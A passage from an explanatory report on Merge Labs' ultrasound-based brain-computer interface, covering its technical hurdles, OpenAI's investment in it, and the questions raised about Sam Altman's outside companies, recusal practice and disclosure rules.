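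The virus also has to reach neurons throughout the brain. A virus injected into brain tissue spreads only a short way, and the blood-brain barrier blocks most viruses in the bloodstream from entering the brain. A human brain weighs roughly 3,000 times as much as a mouse's, which makes delivery harder and helps to explain why Core Memory put the cost of treating one adult so high. Starting with a single region would be cheaper and safer, but Merge would give up much of the wide coverage its founders want.

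Sonogenetics, a related field, makes cells sensitive to ultrasound so that sound can control them, whereas Merge's reporters would let ultrasound read them. Rice (2025) writes in *Sonogenetics Offers Promise to Startup Neurotech Firms* that commercial use depends on precise genetic targeting, safe and lasting delivery, and equipment that works outside the laboratory that invented it. In April 2026, the Salk Institute (2026) announced an award of up to $41.3 million to develop ultrasound-sensitive proteins, a wearable device and a route to clinical use. Progress on delivery in sonogenetics could also help Merge.

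### Getting sound through the skull

In February 2026, the journal Nature asked whether the science behind Merge is sound. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'* summarises the answer as being that the technology needs decades more development and that blood flow cannot be used to read intentions in real time because it is an indirect and relatively slow measure. The article does not name the experts behind this assessment.

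The objection about speed is right for uses like live speech, but "impossible" is too strong. Caltech's decoder ran live in monkeys, with a delay of a few seconds. Il Sole 24 Ore also mentions tinnitus, depression, addiction and eating disorders, where monitoring and stimulating several regions may matter more than speed. A molecular reporter would replace the indirect signal, if Merge can make and deliver one.

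For a device outside the head, the skull may be the harder problem. Brainhack's *Functional ultrasound through the skull* assumes that bone removes 10 decibels per centimetre for each megahertz and that sound crosses 0.7 cm of it each way, so the round trip costs 14 decibels per megahertz. Lowering the frequency reduces this loss, but it also weakens the echo, because the power that blood cells scatter rises with the fourth power of frequency. Compared with imaging at 5 MHz without a skull, the total loss in decibels at a frequency of f megahertz is then

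$$L(f) = 14f + 40\log_{10}\frac{5}{f}.$$

The loss is smallest near 1.25 MHz, which matches Brainhack's result. Even at that frequency, the loss is about 42 decibels, so the echo carries roughly 14,000 times less power. The wavelength is about 1.2 mm, whereas the open-skull experiments showed detail of 0.1 mm. The thinner bone at the temples would help, but only for the parts of the brain that a probe can image from there.

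The skull also distorts the sound that gets through. Sound travels faster in bone than in soft tissue, and the bone varies in thickness, so the skull changes the arrival times of echoes from a single point by different amounts across the probe. Software can correct for this if it is given the skull's shape or can infer it from the echoes.

Aleph produced the best evidence that these problems are not hopeless. Its *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (June 2026) presented a 3D image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the intact skull. The company believed it was the most detailed image of its kind. The team infused tiny gas bubbles into the blood for four minutes. Each bubble appears as a blur about one ultrasound wavelength wide, but software can locate the centre of the blur much more precisely. Combining millions of these positions produces a map with finer detail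 than the wavelength would normally allow.

The image shows anatomy, and Aleph did not decode any thoughts from it. The current method would not suit a BCI, because it needs an infusion of bubbles and takes minutes to build one picture. Aleph ultimately wants to image blood flow without bubbles, which is harder because red blood cells return a much weaker echo. The company argues that ordinary processing keeps only about 0.1% of the data a probe receives, and that a model trained on the raw signals could recover much more. This is plausible, although much of what processing discards may be noise. If Aleph is right, the most valuable AI model for ultrasound might be one that forms the image, before decoding starts.

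All this matters less for a first device on the dura than for the external version that a mass market would probably require.

### What Merge has done since January

Merge's main public step since its launch is a hardware deal. On 1 September 2026, Butterfly Network (2026) announced a multi-year licence that gives Merge access to its Poseidon family of ultrasound chips. Merge will pay upfront, milestone and technology access fees, and will pay for hardware it has committed to buy. Butterfly also expects royalties if Merge sells a product. The announcement did not include the amounts.

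Butterfly becomes Merge's only partner for ultrasound chips of its type, which combine tiny vibrating sensors with electronics on the same piece of silicon, but it may license them to Merge's competitors. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that Bridge Neurotech, another BCI company, had raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound without surgery and would also license Butterfly's chips. The chips alone therefore won't give Merge an advantage, which will have to come from its proteins, its own device designs or its AI.

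Merge co-founder Tyson Aflalo said the company wanted the "fastest and safest path" to the best technology while allowing research on applications along the way. Using existing chips fits that plan because Merge doesn't have to finish a custom device before it starts collecting the recordings a decoding model would need.

OpenAI and Merge appear to have published no joint paper, model or dataset by early December 2026. Merge promised at its launch to share progress and tools, according to Pulse 2.0's *Merge Labs*, but set no date. Eleven months is a short time for a laboratory whose plans span decades, and the companies may be working together privately. If they publish, protein design is the more likely subject of a first result, because that work can begin without a large collection of brain recordings.

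## OpenAI's devices and Altman's outside companies: where the deal fits

When OpenAI invested in Merge, it was already moving into hardware and had done business with several companies in which Altman had an interest. Merge looks like a small, long-term bet compared with the hardware plans. OpenAI's dealings with Altman's other companies also raise the question of whose interests the investment serves.

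### A speaker soon, a brain interface much later

In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it was buying io, a hardware start-up founded by Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief. OpenAI wanted to build devices designed around AI. TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* gives the price as $6.5 billion. io's engineers joined OpenAI, while Ive's design firm, LoveFrom, stayed independent and works with them.

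Most of what is public about OpenAI's first device with Jony Ive comes from press leaks. In February, MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026), citing The Information, described a speaker that would learn about its users and their surroundings and go on sale in early 2027. OpenAI was also developing a smart lamp and considering glasses. *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the speaker has a battery, no screen, and parts that move on their own. By August, Bloomberg was describing a portable, doughnut-shaped device costing more than $300. Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?* adds that it may launch in 2027 and that OpenAI is in a legal dispute with Apple. The speaker does not appear to have gone on sale by early December 2026. OpenAI is also designing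 its own AI chips for data centres with Broadcom.

OpenAI owns io, so it can decide what io builds, when its products go on sale and which models they run. It has much less control over Merge, where its stake is probably below 30%. Swetlitz reports that OpenAI also has the right to send an observer to Merge's board. Observers normally attend meetings without a vote, and in January OpenAI had not yet chosen one. The investment was also much smaller, since the whole Merge round came to about 4% of the price of io.

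Both projects fit OpenAI's argument that technology improves when people can express intent more directly. For healthy people, though, the speaker may compete strongly with a BCI. People talk at about 150 words a minute, roughly twice as fast as the best speech BCIs, and need no surgery. A device that can see the room and remember its owner could also infer some of what they want. A BCI would have to offer something speech can't, such as silent use in public.

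The speaker could still help Merge indirectly. Software that infers what someone means from a half-finished sentence and a camera image does a similar job to the "AI operating systems" OpenAI described in January. Some of that software might be adapted for brain signals, although OpenAI has announced no plan to do this.

### Altman's position at Merge

OpenAI lists Altman among Merge's co-founders "in a personal capacity". An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that Altman could keep his seat on Merge's board if he stopped being OpenAI's chief executive, so he does not hold it as OpenAI's representative.

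According to Merge, the rest of the board consisted only of its "four other co-founders." OpenAI names five other co-founders, so either one of them has no seat or one of the counts is wrong. Either way, the board had no independent director in January, and none from Bain Capital, the lead investor. Any independent check on the deal had to come from the investors' side, including OpenAI's board.

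In April the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman holds no equity in Merge, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). If that is right, a higher price for Merge would not directly make him richer. Some of the January coverage had treated him as an owner, and Blockchain News wrote that he already held "a personal stake as co-founder". Altman also holds no direct equity in OpenAI. The BCI company he is known to have invested in is Neuralink, Merge's main rival, as Swetlitz notes.

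Altman can still have a conflict of interest without owning shares. A director of Merge has a legal duty to act in Merge's interest, and OpenAI's chief executive has the same duty to OpenAI. Both companies benefit when the research goes well, but their interests differ when they negotiate with each other. For example, Merge would benefit from cheap computing power and full control of its brain recordings, while OpenAI would benefit from payment and access to those recordings.

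Altman also has personal reasons to want Merge to succeed. Its success would vindicate an idea he has promoted since 2017, help him in his rivalry with Musk, and benefit Alex Blania, his partner at Tools for Humanity. Merge could also grant him shares later. None of this is improper, but it gives OpenAI a reason to have someone other than Altman judge whether the deal is good.

### Helion, Stoke Space and the rest of the portfolio

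Altman's outside investments were a problem for OpenAI's board well before Merge. When the directors briefly removed him in November 2023, some of them felt they knew too little about his start-ups to judge how he might gain from OpenAI's deals, the Journal reported. He has stakes in hundreds of companies and has pledged start-up shares as collateral for a JPMorgan credit line, which he has used to fund further investments. A rise in the value of his shares could therefore help him even if he doesn't sell any.

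Far more of his own money is at stake in Helion, a company trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. In court in May, Altman confirmed that he owned about a third of it, a stake worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025, GeekWire reports. According to the Journal's account, he had proposed that OpenAI put roughly $500 million into a funding round of about $1 billion. Helion was then running low on cash and had fallen behind on a promised breakthrough. The round would have valued the company at around $35 billion, compared with $5.4 billion before. If the $35 billion included the new money, the existing shares would have been worth $34 billion, and Altman's stake would have risen on paper to about

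$$1.65 \times \frac{34}{5.4} \approx 10.4 \text{ billion dollars.}$$

OpenAI declined. Employees who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology would work, and some stayed out of an internal channel about the deal because they feared their messages would end up in court. OpenAI instead signed an agreement giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, about the output of 25 Hoover Dams.

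The electricity agreement may matter more for understanding Merge than the investment OpenAI refused. Helion has cited the agreement to prospective investors while trying to raise $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion. By the same calculation, that valuation would make Altman's stake worth about $4.5 billion. So OpenAI can help raise a company's value by agreeing to work with it, even without buying a share. Its promise to collaborate with Merge could have the same effect.

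In the summer of 2025, Altman also approached the rocket maker Stoke Space and proposed that OpenAI buy it or take a controlling stake. The pitch included building data centres in space. Altman's husband had invested in Stoke through Hydrazine, the couple's family office. People close to OpenAI later said the talks were no longer active, and in February 2026 Altman publicly called data centres in space "ridiculous". Because of investments like this one, questions about Altman's interests have to cover his family's funds as well as shares in his own name.

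A document shown at Musk's trial against OpenAI listed nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had done business with OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Merge was not listed, but the document gave values for 31 December 2025, two weeks before OpenAI announced the Merge deal, so this is weak evidence that Altman has no shares in Merge. The table compares Merge with five of Altman's other companies.

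| Company | Altman's interest | OpenAI's dealings |
|---|---|---|
| Helion (fusion power) | About $1.7 billion | Declined to invest; has the right to buy electricity |
| Retro Biosciences (longevity) | $258 million | Built a protein-design model with it |
| Reddit (social media) | Over $600 million when it went public in 2024; sold by the end of 2025 | Content deal in May 2024 |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | Computing deal worth $10 billion |
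| Stoke Space (rockets) | Investment through the family office | Talks about a takeover, no longer active |
| Merge Labs (BCIs) | Co-founder and director; reportedly no equity | Investment and research collaboration |

Judging by the dollar figures, Merge looks like one of the milder cases. The size of a deal is a poor guide to the size of the conflict, though, because Altman's stake in Cerebras is tiny compared with his wealth even though the computing deal is enormous.

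### Is the deal circular?

Journalists at Built In and elsewhere called the Merge investment circular as soon as OpenAI announced it. Padmanabhan (2026), in *OpenAI backs Sam Altman’s brain-computer interface startup Merge Labs*, described it as another layer in an "increasingly circular web of deals" around OpenAI. The worry is that OpenAI's money and models make its chief executive's start-up more valuable. If Merge then sells a device that connects people to AI, the device could bring users to OpenAI and make OpenAI more valuable too.

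In a circular deal in the AI industry, a supplier usually invests in a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. Both can then report growth with little new money from outside. Merge would fit that description if it spent OpenAI's investment on OpenAI's services, but neither company has disclosed such an arrangement. The arrangement would make little difference to OpenAI's accounts. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion, and the whole Merge round is about 0.03% of that.

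The strongest objection to the deal is that OpenAI might have paid too much, or promised too much help, because its chief executive was on the other side. OpenAI's hope of gaining users from Merge's products is a weaker objection, since companies often invest in start-ups for that reason and OpenAI's other shareholders would benefit too.

Bain Capital's role as lead investor suggests that OpenAI did not overpay, because Bain had no obvious reason to do Altman a favour at its own expense. This evidence is limited, because the $850 million target had been in the press for five months and Bain may have accepted a price that others had proposed. Bain's involvement also does not show whether OpenAI is providing its computing power and researchers at a fair price, since Bain benefits as a shareholder if Merge gets them cheaply.

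### How far the safeguards reach

OpenAI generally answers such concerns by saying that Altman recuses himself when it deals with his companies and that the board has rules for these cases. In March 2024, after the inquiry into Altman's removal, OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and new board committees. The reconstituted board also set up an audit committee to review possible conflicts. Business Today notes that the details of the safeguards never became public, so outsiders can't tell what the committee must approve or what information it receives.

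It is less clear whether anyone applied these rules to Merge. Fintool quotes OpenAI as saying that the investment "underwent independent board review", but the quotation is poor evidence. Fintool gives no source for it, and the article is bylined to an AI agent and gets the size of OpenAI's investment wrong. OpenAI did not mention a review in its announcement, and no first-hand statement about one appears to be public. A review is still quite likely, since OpenAI had a policy and good reason to expect criticism.

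Altman has also recused himself from deals with Helion. On 12 May 2026, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him in court what that involved, and Altman testified that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". He said he was recused "on both sides" of a 2024 agreement with Helion and did not sign it. He knew of a second agreement in March 2026 but said he wasn't familiar with its details.

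That leaves Altman room to influence a deal heavily at the start. He testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and that he vouched for it as a good deal. He also took part in OpenAI's negotiations with Reddit. He said the board had asked him to because he had the most context, that other people were in the room, and that the board approved the final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

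A chief executive who chooses which deals his colleagues review can influence the outcome without voting, especially if those colleagues report to him. OpenAI's refusal of the Helion proposal shows that it could turn Altman down, but the fear among employees who reviewed the proposal suggests that doing so was uncomfortable. For Merge, the risk of such influence would lie mostly before the formal decision, because Altman was planning the company while running OpenAI, its largest investor. Neither he nor OpenAI appears to have said publicly whether or when he stepped back from the Merge talks.

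Recusal also works only if the people who take over are independent. The House Oversight Committee (2026) noted in its 8 May letter to Altman that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, holds stakes in two start-ups Altman backed and a share of Altman's family fund. If Altman leaves a decision to Brockman, part of the conflict may remain. Outside directors with no such ties would be a safer choice.

### Congress, the states and the share sale

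The committee is investigating whether executives use money from nonprofits to inflate the value of companies in which they have an interest. Its chairman, James Comer, cited the proposed Helion investment but did not mention Merge. He asked OpenAI for a briefing and for documents by 22 May, including everything since 2015 about its audit committee and all its past and present conflict-of-interest policies. If the audit committee reviewed the Merge deal, the request would cover those records.

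On 12 May, the day Altman testified, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to examine OpenAI's documents ahead of its expected share sale. Musk was seeking $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal from his OpenAI posts. The attorneys general and Musk's lawyers had reasons to make Altman's dealings look bad, but Altman confirmed under oath the central fact about Helion, the size of his stake.

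On 8 June, OpenAI said it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document a company needs before it can sell shares to the public. It had not decided when to go ahead and warned that "it may be a while". In *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, Chang (2026) expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny of OpenAI's related-party transactions, which are deals with people or firms closely tied to its leadership. However, a confidential draft goes only to the SEC, and the company does not have to publish it until 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. OpenAI does not appear to have published the draft by early December 2026, so the size and terms of the Merge investment remain undisclosed.

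Even a public filing by OpenAI might leave out the Merge deal. SEC rules require a company to describe any deal worth more than $120,000 in which one of its executives has a material interest, but they generally make an exception when the executive's only interest is a seat on the other company's board. The Merge deal might qualify for that exception if Altman really has no shares in the company, whereas a deal with Helion would not, because he owns about a third of it. OpenAI might still disclose the Merge deal, either because its lawyers decide that co-founding a company amounts to more than sitting on its board or because of the criticism.
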